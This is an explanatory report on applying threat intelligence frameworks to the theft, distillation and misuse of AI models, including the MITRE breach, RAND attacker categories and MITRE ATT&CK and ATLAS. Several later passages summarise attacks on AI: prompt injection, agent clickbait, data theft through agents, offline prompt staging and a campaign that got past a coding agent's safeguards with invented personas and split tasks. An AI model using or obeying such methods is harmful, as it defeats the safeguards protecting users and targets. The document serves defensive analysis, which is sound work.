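# Threat intelligence frameworks applied to the theft and misuse of AI models

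## AI models as targets, and the vocabulary of threat intelligence

Cyber threat intelligence is the study of who attacks computer systems, what they want, what they can do and how they operate. Analysts produce it to help defenders decide what to protect first, and against whom. Its methods come from military intelligence, and most of its vocabulary comes from work on ordinary office networks. Companies that build AI models now apply it to those models, which adversaries can steal, imitate remotely or misuse.

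### The parts of a deployed model

The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Once training ends, they are a set of files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive. Anyone who has the files and enough suitable processors can run the model. The training data are the text, images, code and human ratings on which the developer trained the model. The code includes the programs that trained the model and those that combine the weights with a user's request to compute an answer.

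The serving system is the fleet of machines that does this for customers all day. It holds the weights in memory, checks accounts, usually screens requests and answers for forbidden content, and keeps logs. Customers reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers. They never receive the weights. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal those, though people can still misuse them.)

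An adversary may want three things from an AI model: its weights, its abilities, or the use of it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on private machines, with no account to suspend and no logs for the developer to read, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. A rival who wants the model's abilities can send it many requests and train a different model on the answers, a process called distillation. An adversary who wants to use the model, for instance to write malicious software or run a fraud, needs only an account, either their own or someone else's. Other aims, such as corrupting the training data or knocking the service offline, do not involve getting something out of the model.

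### An ordinary intrusion

The vocabulary of threat intelligence is easier to learn from a real case. One of the better documented cases, though not about AI, is a breach at MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation that maintains the best-known catalogue of attacker behaviour. In April 2024, MITRE (2024) disclosed that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into NERVE, an unclassified network for research and prototyping.

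The intruder first got in on 31 December 2023, according to Security Affairs' *MITRE attributes the recent attack to China-linked UNC5221*. It exploited two zero-day flaws, which the vendor had not yet fixed, in Ivanti Connect Secure, an appliance that lets staff connect to a network from outside. The intruder bypassed the second login step by taking over the sessions of users who had already logged in. It then used a compromised administrator account to move into the VMware systems, which run many virtual computers on each physical server.

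*Infiltrating Defenses*, a post by two MITRE staff, Crumpton and Clancy (2024), describes what the intruder did next. On 5 January the intruder used the administrator's credentials to establish control over the infrastructure. On 7 January it installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and a web shell called BEEFLUSH, a script on a web server through which an outsider can run commands. It also created its own virtual machines directly on the hypervisor, the layer of software that runs them, bypassing the central management console, so the console's inventory did not list them. The intruder sent data out of the network through its own command channel. MITRE found no sign that its main corporate network or its partners' systems were affected, and in its closing statement it blamed a Chinese state adversary.

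### From log entries to intelligence

The industry body CREST's *What Is Cyber Threat Intelligence and How Is It Used?* (2024) distinguishes between data, information and intelligence, terms that people often use interchangeably. A log line recording that someone has switched on SSH, a tool for controlling a machine remotely, is data. A list showing that this keeps happening outside normal maintenance hours is information. It becomes intelligence when an analyst compares the list with reports of similar break-ins, works out what is probably happening and tells someone who has a decision to make.

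CREST defines a threat as an adversary's intent and capability to target an asset. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a wider definition. Its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Special Publication 800-150; Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) includes any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system by such means as unauthorised access, disclosure or destruction. A clerk accidentally leaking a file would be a threat under NIST's definition but not under CREST's. The narrower definition is more useful for theft and misuse of AI models because an analyst who applies it has to consider the adversary's purpose. Under either definition, a threat is only part of a risk, which also depends on how vulnerable the defender is and how much damage would follow.

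Analysts organise the work as a loop called the intelligence cycle, which two staff members at a US Army college devised in 1948.

The first step is **direction**, in which the people who will use the intelligence say what they need to know. The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) treats this as the most important step because it drives all the later ones. The guide recommends that departments value each asset twice, by how much its loss would harm them and by how much it would be worth to an attacker. For an AI developer, the two values can differ, since a retired model that earns nothing may still have weights worth stealing.

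**Collection** is the gathering of material that might answer the question. Some comes from inside the organization, such as network logs and alerts. The rest comes from commercial feeds, criminal forums, messaging channels and sites where researchers publish working attack code. At NERVE, the useful material included the hypervisors' start-up scripts, where the intruder had added a line to relaunch its hidden virtual machines.

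**Analysis** is the step where someone draws a judgement from the collected evidence. MITRE's investigators could list the virtual machines on a server through the management interface or by querying the hypervisor directly. Any machine that appeared only on the second list was suspect. They also compared their findings with outside reporting, and the traces overlapped with ones that the security firm Mandiant had tied to a group it calls UNC5221. Such an overlap supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

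**Dissemination** gets the result to people who can act on it, in a usable form and while it is still current. MITRE published three posts and two scripts that search for hidden virtual machines, one of which came from the security company CrowdStrike. CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, and other government agencies had already issued a joint advisory on the Ivanti flaws, *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024).

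**Feedback** leads to a new round of direction. The agencies warned in that advisory that attackers could fool the tool Ivanti supplied for checking whether an appliance was compromised, so a defender who had been asking whether the check passed now needed a different question. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said that MITRE had taken every step the vendor and the government recommended, and that those steps were clearly not enough.

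Organisations divide the cycle differently. The UK government treats processing, the sorting and cleaning of raw material, as a separate stage, and the Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* has a separate stage for review. CREST acknowledges that in practice the stages blur, with smaller loops running inside the main cycle.

### Three levels, and a muddle over their names

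Strategic intelligence is written in plain prose for directors and ministers. It covers who is likely to target the organisation and what that would mean for it. After NERVE, a board might have read a page saying that a state-backed group was entering organisations through their remote-access appliances and that, according to Clancy, more than 1,700 had been compromised in a month.

The other two levels are the tactical and the operational, and the guides define them differently. CREST uses "tactical" for material on attackers' methods, and "operational" for material on attacks under way or about to happen, including the long lists of addresses and file fingerprints that security software blocks automatically. The UK government guide uses the two words the other way round. The international standard ISO 27002, as quoted in GRC Solutions' *Threat Intelligence ISO 27001:2022 Control 5.7 Explained*,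 uses them as CREST does. The choice makes no substantive difference, but two teams that agree to exchange "tactical intelligence" may send each other quite different things, so it is safer to name the contents.

### Tactics, techniques, procedures, indicators and campaigns

In MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its catalogue, ATT&CK, a tactic is the "why" of an action, the attacker's immediate goal. A technique is the "how", the general way of reaching that goal. A procedure is the specific way in which one attacker carried out a technique. Some of the NERVE intrusion looks like this, with the labels that Crumpton and Clancy gave it in 2024:

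| Tactic | Technique | Procedure at NERVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access | Exploit public-facing application | Used two zero-day flaws in the Ivanti appliance |
| Lateral movement (from machine to machine) | Remote service session hijacking | Took over logged-in users' sessions to reach the VMware systems |
| Persistence (staying in) | Web shell | Planted BEEFLUSH on the VMware management server |
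| Defence evasion | Run virtual instance | Ran virtual machines that the console did not list |
| Exfiltration (getting data out) | Exfiltration over command channel | Sent data out through its own command infrastructure |

An analyst cannot always infer the tactic from the action, because much the same action can serve different purposes. Crumpton and Clancy list the use of valid accounts under initial access and again under persistence, where the intruder logged in to hypervisors.

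Johnson and colleagues define the three terms slightly differently, as levels of detail. They call the highest-level description of an actor's behaviour a tactic, a more detailed one a technique, and the most detailed a procedure. The two sets of definitions rarely lead to different classifications on an office network, but they might with AI models. Someone who sends a model ten thousand questions could be measuring its quality or copying its abilities. The behaviour is the same at any level of detail, so only a definition that includes the goal distinguishes the two.

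Johnson and colleagues define an indicator as a technical trace suggesting that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. Their examples include the internet address of a server that attackers use to control their software, the fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. At NERVE, one indicator was an unexpected "SSH login enabled" message. The message alone did not prove an attack, because administrators enable SSH too. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings, which intruders use to orient themselves but support staff also run all the time. An alert on every use would be excessive, so the paper suggests that recording it may be enough.

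"Campaign" is the loosest of the five terms. Johnson and colleagues leave it out of their glossary, but they describe how analysts find one. Companies in the same line of business share information about separate attacks, notice the same malware and control servers, and begin to suspect the same attacker. MITRE's *Campaigns* uses the word for any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period "with common targets and objectives", even if the group behind it is unknown. One entry, Cutting Edge, describes suspected Chinese espionage that exploited zero-day flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure from as early as December 2023. Its targets were the US defence industry and telecommunications, finance and technology firms in many countries. The NERVE intrusion matches it in suspected actor, method and date, and was very probably part of it.

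### A catalogue of behaviour and lists of requirements

MITRE and NIST both publish frameworks that security teams use every day. These are different kinds of frameworks, though newcomers tend to treat them as competing versions of the same thing.

MITRE said that its last major break-in before NERVE, some fifteen years earlier, led it to create the ATT&CK catalogue, as Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE Reveals Ivanti Breach By Nation State Actor* reported. In 2010 MITRE set up a closely monitored section of its own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to catch them. The teams needed a common list of what attackers do, and in 2013 that list became ATT&CK. MITRE fills it mainly from public reports of real incidents. The entry for web shells, for instance, has an identifier, a tactic, the affected operating systems and a list of cases, including the 2022 attack on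 Ukraine's power grid. ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, has a legal duty to write security standards for federal computer systems, including minimum requirements. Private organisations may also adopt its guidance. Its best-known security publications describe what an organisation should achieve or do. The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes, such as monitoring systems for signs of trouble. Special Publication 800-53 is a long list of controls, the specific safeguards an organisation selects from. Special Publication 800-30 sets out the steps of a risk assessment: identify threats and weaknesses, estimate likelihood and impact, and combine the two.

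The hidden virtual machines at NERVE would appear differently in each of these. ATT&CK would list them as a way intruders have concealed themselves. Under NIST's outcomes, they would be one of many things that good monitoring should catch. The relevant NIST control is a check that a machine has started up with unaltered software. Crumpton and Clancy recommend one such check, VMware's secure boot, as the most effective countermeasure to the intruder's method of relaunching the virtual machines. A risk assessment would estimate how likely such an intrusion is at the organisation in question and how much harm it would do.

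Strom and colleagues warn against using ATT&CK as a checklist, because covering every technique is unrealistic and many techniques look just like normal work. By contrast, a company can implement every item on a list of controls without learning who is likely to attack it. The two kinds of product overlap somewhat, since MITRE attaches suggested mitigations to its techniques and NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST can write a control before anyone has carried out the attack it guards against, whereas MITRE mostly waits for a victim or an investigator to publish details of an attack.

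## Starting from the adversary's aim instead of the perimeter

Much of network security developed around a perimeter, the line between an organisation's own machines and everyone else's. Firewalls, login pages and remote-access appliances sit on that line, and the people who run them focus on whether each connection is allowed in. They have succeeded if nobody unauthorised gets through.

An analyst who works from intelligence starts by asking who wants something the organisation has, what they are able to do, and what would change for them if they got it. Analysts call that change the operational effect, to distinguish it from the technical event. If a rival copies a file of weights, for example, the copying is the technical event, and the operational effect is that the rival now runs the model on private machines. The analyst uses the answers to decide where to put defences, which may be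 far from the perimeter.

### The intrusion kill chain

This approach owes much to *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a 2011 paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They wrote about well-funded groups that spent years breaking into contractors and government agencies for information. They argued that ordinary incident response wrongly assumed that defenders should respond to such groups after a compromise, and that the compromise came from a flaw someone could fix. After a defender patches one flaw, the same group will come back and exploit another.

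The paper borrows the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and divides an intrusion into seven stages. Its main example is an email that reached Lockheed Martin on 3 March 2009.

| Stage | What the intruder does | The email of 3 March 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches targets | Picked five recipients and copied a real form from an aerospace institute's website |
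| Weaponisation | Packs an exploit and a remote-control program into one file | Hid a backdoor installer in a PDF, under simple encryption |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | Sent it from a Yahoo account in the name of someone who worked at the institute |
| Exploitation | Triggers the hidden code | Relied on an Adobe Acrobat flaw that had no patch yet |
| Installation | Plants a backdoor | Would have saved it in the Internet Explorer folder |
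| Command and control | Opens a channel to the outside | Would have contacted one particular server through ordinary web requests |
| Actions on objectives | Takes what it came for | Never got this far |

An intruder has to complete every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. The next two emails show this. On 4 March the same Yahoo account sent different people a PDF about a missile defence conference, containing the same exploit, encryption key and backdoor. On 23 March a new account sent a PowerPoint file under the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup". It carried an exploit unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders, and Microsoft didn't issue a patch until May. But the intruder reused the old backdoor and control server, and an internet address from the 4 March email. The defenders already knew all three, so they were able to stop the attack.

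Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. One case, which they chose from their own employer's files, is limited support for such a broad claim. The argument works when intruders reuse their tools, as the authors think they must to keep costs down, and when the defender has a defense in place at a stage the intruder can't avoid. An employee who already has access can skip most of the chain.

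The paper also has a method for working out intent. Analysts compare intrusions over months or years, group those that share tools into campaigns, and look at who received the emails and what the intruders took. This may also identify the culprit, but that isn't the main goal. The March emails show why grouping is useful. Someone who saw only the celebrity email would probably have taken it for ordinary crime, but the backdoor linked it to a sender who had been writing to people about aerospace and missile defence.

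Hutchins and colleagues still relied partly on the perimeter. In their definition, an intruder must "develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary", so the kill chain does not cover a person who needs no payload and breaches no boundary.

### Zero trust

Other security designers stopped relying on a trusted boundary but did not take up the study of adversaries. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, that a large organisation no longer has a single perimeter to defend, because its staff work from home on their own devices and cloud companies hold much of its data. An attacker who gets past a perimeter can often move around freely behind it, as the intruder at NERVE did for a while.

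Designers of zero-trust systems assume that an attacker is already inside the network, so the system trusts a connection from the office no more than one from a café. Before it opens a session, it checks who is asking, from what device and with what permission, and it gives each account access only to what that account needs.

A zero trust network doesn't assume a particular attacker, so it would look much the same whether its owner feared a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. The owner can therefore build it without knowing who will attack, but the design doesn't show which of a hundred databases somebody would spend a year trying to reach. Zero trust is fairly easy to combine with an approach that starts from the adversary's aim, since Rose and colleagues want organisations to keep reassessing the risks to their assets, and intelligence about adversaries can inform that work.

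### A paying customer, seen both ways

Suppose a company sells access to a model through an API, and one of its customers is a small software consultancy. The consultancy pays by card and logs in with a valid key. It sends 60,000 requests a day, which is within its contract's limit of 80,000. Nearly all of them are for full worked solutions to programming and mathematics problems.

The activity passes every boundary check. The API key is genuine, the payment clears, the traffic is under the limit, and the content filter does not block mathematics. Zero trust adds nothing here, because the account does belong to the consultancy and has permission to use the model. There is no exploit, backdoor or control channel, so if this is an attack, it began at the last stage of the kill chain.

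An analyst would ask who wants 60,000 worked solutions a day. It could be a tutoring company, a university group testing the model, a reseller with its own customers, or a rival training a different model on the answers. The analyst can't tell which from one account's traffic.

The analyst then finds eleven other accounts that pay with the same two cards as the consultancy. All twelve start and stop within minutes of one another, and no two ever send the same problem, which suggests that someone has divided a single long list among them. When the provider suspends one account, the other eleven begin sending its share of the problems within an hour. Twice a day, every account also sends the same few questions with known answers, which is a good way to check whether the provider has started to degrade its output.

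Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. A firm with several teams may share a card, careful engineers run quality tests, and ordinary software often switches to a spare key when one stops working. It is harder to explain all of them together as innocent. In *The Model Was Not Breached. It Was Mined*, a post on the threat intelligence blog AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) suggests calling distillation traffic hostile only if the collection is also coordinated, concealed, evasive and on an industrial scale. US agencies and Anthropic have described real pools of accounts that behave this way. By that standard, the twelve accounts look like a campaign, though a small one.

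The analyst could be wrong, because a judgement about intent is never quite as definite as a boundary check. The logs don't show what happens to the answers after they leave, and the twelve accounts might belong to a start-up dodging a volume limit to build something harmless. A real collector can also hide by mixing in ordinary requests, which, as Wes points out, makes the content of the prompts a weak signal.

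A provider can match its response to its confidence. Asking the twelve customers to prove who they are, or slowing them down, does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. A public accusation against a rival needs much better evidence. Writing down the competing explanations beforehand, with the observation that would rule out each one, also helps. If the accounts belong to a reseller, for instance, the reseller should be able to name its customers.

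### Intent, capability and opportunity

CREST's definition of a threat has two parts, intent and capability. Many practitioners add opportunity. Lee (2015), in *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, holds that a threat exists only when all three are present, so a skilled and determined group with no way in is not currently a threat. Michael Cloppert, one of the kill chain's inventors, uses the same three parts in an introduction for the training company SANS, but defines opportunity more narrowly. He counts a product flaw as an opportunity only once the adversary knows about it. Opportunity also depends on timing. For example, a fake email about benefits is more likely to work during the weeks when staff choose their benefits.

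The opportunity to steal model weights is much like the opportunity to steal any secret file, and the owner can reduce it by keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access. Extraction and misuse are different because the developer sells the access they require to anyone who can pay. The developer can't withdraw that access without closing the business, so an assessment of either threat has to rely on intent and capability.

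Cloppert thinks that an adversary's intent follows from the defender's industry and that the defender can do nothing to influence it. That seems too strong for AI, because nobody has much reason to steal a model if an equally good one is free to download. But Cloppert also advises defenders to match each actor's intent to the harm it could do and ignore the harms that don't fit, and this advice is sound. For example, a group that wants to copy data quietly has no reason to knock the service offline, since this would draw attention.

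Lee adds that organisations need to understand themselves before they study anyone else. An AI developer could start with a table like this one.

| Asset | Who might want it | Effect they want | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A foreign intelligence service; an insider with a buyer | To run the model privately, without safeguards or logs | A route to the machines that hold them, or an employee who has one |
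| The model's abilities | A rival developer | A comparable model for much less money | Accounts, and a great many answers |
| Use of the model | Fraudsters; writers of malicious software | More victims for the same number of skilled people | One account, their own or a stolen one |
| Training methods | A rival developer; a state that backs one | To skip months or years of research | A talkative employee, or sight of the right document |

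Training methods are easy to overlook because no single file contains them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found them harder to contain than weights, since someone can reveal one in a short conversation or leave it on a screen. The same actor can also appear in several rows. A state-backed developer that fails to steal a model's weights may query the model instead, and a company that assigns each row to a separate team could miss the switch.

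### Turning the table into questions

An intelligence requirement is a question whose answer will change somebody's decision. "What are the threats to our models?" doesn't qualify, because no particular decision hangs on it. These three might:

1. Which groups have broken into companies that hold model weights, or into suppliers we share with them, in the past year, and how did they get in? The head of infrastructure has to decide by March whether to copy the weights to a second data centre.
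2. Do the accounts that request the most worked solutions belong to separate customers, or does one organisation control several of them? The sales director has to decide whether large accounts must prove their identity.
3. Who is selling ways around our safeguards, and what do the buyers do with them? The safety team has to decide what to fix before the next release.

All this takes people, and small companies have few to spare. ISACA's *Cyberthreat Intelligence as a Proactive Extension to Incident Response* lists difficulties with data, technology, analysis, sharing, management and staffing. Buying intelligence from a vendor doesn't remove these difficulties. Kime (2017) reports in *Threat Intelligence* that few if any vendors offered to help clients plan and direct the work. If nobody fits a vendor's feed to the organisation, the feed is, in Lee's words, "an inapplicable mass of data".

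So a company of twenty people should probably not buy a feed. It can write one or two requirements and answer them roughly, using published reports and its own logs. If it only rents a model from someone else, it has no weights to lose and can skip the first question. A start-up that has trained a valuable model is in a harder position, because it can't afford analysts and its small size won't deter anyone who wants the model.

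### How capable is the adversary?

The phrase "a capable state actor" is vague. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) offers a common scale for describing attackers. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from the leading AI companies, and defined five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each category describes the most resources that an operation of its kind could draw on.

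| Category | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to the organisation | Criminal syndicates; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
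| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other help from a state | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

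The categories apply to operations rather than actors. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore needs to know how much a state wants its model as well as how skilled that state's hackers are. RAND matches each category to a security level that should withstand operations in that category.

RAND admits that a single scale is a simplification, because money, skill, staff and access don't always go together. OC3, for example, includes both a lone researcher with a grudge and a criminal syndicate. RAND groups them because a company has to invest about as much to guard against either, although the measures differ.

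Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026, but an operation can now do more with the same budget. In an earlier RAND study, novices and fairly technical people had up to eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025 to solve a set of hacking exercises, and they almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking. The exercises had no defenders who might notice and fight back, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on a well-watched network, but they still make a 2024 estimate of what OC1 can do out of date.

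The scale also covers only theft, since RAND left the misuse of legitimate access out of its study. The consultancy with twelve accounts is hard to place because it may have the budget of an OC3 actor but needs no hacking skill.

### Do the basics make all this unnecessary?

One well-supported objection to studying attackers is that basic defences help against all of them. A patched server, for example, is harder for anyone to break into. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models with advanced hacking skills would be widely available within months. Their advice, as CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported, was largely what it had been for decades: "Success will come from getting the basics right". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that even an OC1 attacker could plausibly exploit exposed passwords, badly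 configured systems or a former employee's knowledge, because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes.

Advocates of threat intelligence mostly agree. Lee wants organisations to do the basics first, until more effort brings little return. Cloppert would leave viruses and other opportunistic attacks to standard tools and reserve analysts for adversaries who deliberately target the organisation.

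Basic security measures are not enough in two cases, though. The first is defence against an OC4 or OC5 adversary, which can mean isolated buildings and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company needs some reason to think such an adversary is interested in it before it accepts those restrictions. The second is the API, where patches and strong passwords don't stop paying customers from abusing their access.

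Some proposals give human intent more weight than a scale of budgets and headcounts does. One is the *National Security AI Threat Framework*, which sets out a vocabulary for describing the people behind a hostile operation that uses AI, their objectives, and the operation's political, economic and social effects. Its author announced it on Futurium, an EU community forum, after trying it on 23 of 29 scenarios from NATO's cyber defence centre. It is a first version, tested by its own author, and the forum post gives it no official standing. It could help describe misuse because it covers operations that use AI, but it has less to offer on the theft of a model.

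### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

A model's safeguards are also a perimeter. They check each prompt much as a firewall checks each connection, to keep the model from producing what the developer doesn't want. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of such guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

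The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The set of prompts a policy forbids is infinite, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof. For any large number n, the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are finitely many programs of length n or less and each prints at most one prompt.

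Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. Then someone could write a program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first pair the checker accepts, and prints that prompt. This program contains the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, the whole program is far shorter than n bits. A short program would then print a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker never confirms any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

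Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the argument as it stands. The checker can't confirm a statement about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a filter doesn't need to confirm that statement to block the prompt. The search also goes through the forbidden prompts in order of length, which requires a program that can tell forbidden prompts from permitted ones, and such a program would already be a perfect filter.

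*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a clearer condition for a perfect safeguard. For a model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on printing one particular password meets that condition, but nobody has an algorithm for deciding whether an output would help someone build a weapon. Developers therefore can't promise perfect safeguards in general, but they can for some narrow rules. The condition doesn't show how often real safeguards fail.

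Vassilev's theorem does not favour monitoring over fixed defences either. The paper counts monitoring among the guardrails, and an updated set of rules is still finite, so the theorem still applies to it. Updating is useful for a practical reason: a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. The attacker then has to search for another, and the proof does not show how to find one.

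In the announcement, Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attack prompts, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than "attackers' resources". Hutchins and colleagues reasoned the same way about intruders who have to replace their tools. A developer can't tell whether it has met that goal without some idea of who the attackers are and what they can spend.

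Even a perfect filter would not have stopped the consultancy, because its twelve accounts sent only permitted questions.

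## Describing attacks on AI with the MITRE and NIST frameworks

An analyst who describes the twelve accounts in ordinary words will find it hard to learn whether anyone else has seen the same thing, because others may describe it differently. Three public frameworks supply shared labels for attacks on AI models: MITRE's ATT&CK, its companion ATLAS, and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learning systems. Analysts use the MITRE catalogues to break an attack into separate actions. NIST's taxonomy sorts whole attacks by what the attacker wanted from the model, what they could control and what they knew.

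### ATT&CK

MITRE arranges ATT&CK as a set of tables. Each column has a tactic at the top and the techniques that serve it underneath, and many techniques divide into sub-techniques. The tables link to entries for groups (clusters of activity that analysts track under one name), campaigns, software and mitigations. The largest table, Enterprise, covers office and cloud systems, while separate tables cover phones and industrial equipment.

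Two release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026) for version 19 and MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) for version 20, give these counts for Enterprise:

| | Version 19 (28 April 2026) | Version 20 (13 October 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tactics | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Groups | 174 | 178 |
| Campaigns | 56 | 57 |
| Pieces of software | 821 | 842 |
| Detection strategies | 697 | 703 |

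MITRE's entry for *Query Public AI Services*, for example, which was added in version 19, defines the technique as using services such as chatbots to gather and analyse public information about targets. The entry cites one group as an example. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used language models to find think tanks, government bodies and experts to target with phishing emails. The only mitigation listed is a general one for behaviour that happens before a break-in, with a note that preventive controls can't easily stop this behaviour.

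The entry also links to a detection strategy, which sets out how defenders might catch a technique and includes analytics that specify what to look for. MITRE introduced these strategies in version 18 to replace the older detection notes (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2025). MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) has only one analytic, in which MITRE concedes that much of the activity is not visible to the target and suggests watching for later stages of the attack. A count of 703 strategies therefore overstates how much defenders can detect.

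The target can't see those queries, but the company that runs the chatbot can. MITRE writes ATT&CK mainly for the organisation under attack, but the evidence for this entry may be in the AI developer's own logs.

Version 19 also added a technique called "generate content", with sub-techniques for written and audio-visual material. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, MITRE's research programme with industry, the audio-visual sub-technique includes cloned voices, live altered video and forged identity documents. It covers material made by hand with editing tools as well as by AI, so analysts can't tell from the label alone whether an attacker used a model. The same version has a campaign entry for an operation that used Claude Code agents against about 30 organisations. The Center says the operators got past the model's safeguards by inventing personas and splitting the attack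 into small tasks.

All of these describe attackers who use AI. Version 20 of ATT&CK covers more attacks on AI itself. According to a Japanese security news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, it added prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads, and the theft of data through AI agents. It also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems as a campaign. ATT&CK and ATLAS now overlap more, and an analyst can often find a label for the same action in both.

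Version 19 of ATT&CK split the tactic "defence evasion", used in older work, into "stealth" and "defence impairment". The distinction depends on the attacker's intent, and impairment covers disabling security tools or altering logs (Positive Technologies, *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*). Some techniques appear under both. Crumpton and Clancy put the hidden virtual machines at NERVE under defence evasion in 2024, but they would probably go under stealth today.

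### ATLAS

ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK. The data file for release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics, 14 of which link to a tactic in ATT&CK. They run from reconnaissance, through initial access, persistence and lateral movement, to exfiltration and impact.

The same tactic name can mean different things in ATLAS and ATT&CK. In ATLAS, "collection" means gathering AI artefacts, such as models and datasets, and "defence evasion" means avoiding security software that uses AI. ATLAS also kept defence evasion as a single tactic after ATT&CK had split it. An analyst who moves labels from one catalogue to the other therefore has to recheck the definitions.

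Two tactics exist only in ATLAS:

- AI model access covers every way of reaching a model, from an API, or a product with a model inside it, to full knowledge of the model's internals. It even includes access to the physical place where a system collects its data. Many attackers get this access by opening an account, which is why a catalogue of break-ins has no obvious place for it.
- AI attack staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training a substitute, poisoning the target or crafting inputs to fool it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline. Someone might try ten thousand prompts on a similar model at home and send the real one only the prompt that worked, so the developer's logs would show a single request.

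Many of the recently added techniques target agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. In October 2025 MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, according to Zenity, a company that sells agent security and helped write them. The list in MITRE's ATLAS *Updates* (2025) includes stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools an agent has, and sending data out through those tools.

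The first ATLAS update of 2026 added more techniques. Zenity describes one, "AI agent clickbait", in which a web page lures a browsing agent into clicking or copying something harmful. Another, "AI service API", came from the SesameOp backdoor, whose operators passed commands through OpenAI's Assistants API so that the traffic looked like ordinary use of AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from the latest phase of a continuing project with companies. That phase ended with the April updates. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, so a mapping to ATLAS needs to include the release number.

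### How mature is a technique?

MITRE gives each ATLAS technique one of three maturity levels. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that it works in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means someone has carried it out against a realistic system, for instance in an authorised test. "Realised" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The levels help readers tell laboratory attacks from common crimes, which may otherwise be listed together without distinction in a young field.

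The levels record what somebody has documented, but are easily misread as measures of how hard a technique is or how often people use it. For example, ATLAS labels reading journals and conference papers to learn about an organisation's AI as only "feasible", while it labels reading preprints for the same purpose as "demonstrated", even though attackers who can read preprints can surely read journals too.

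A technique and its sub-techniques can also have different levels. Acquiring public AI artefacts is realised, but acquiring datasets, one of its sub-techniques, is only demonstrated. An analyst who applies the technique's level to this sub-technique claims more than the catalogue supports.

### The NIST taxonomy

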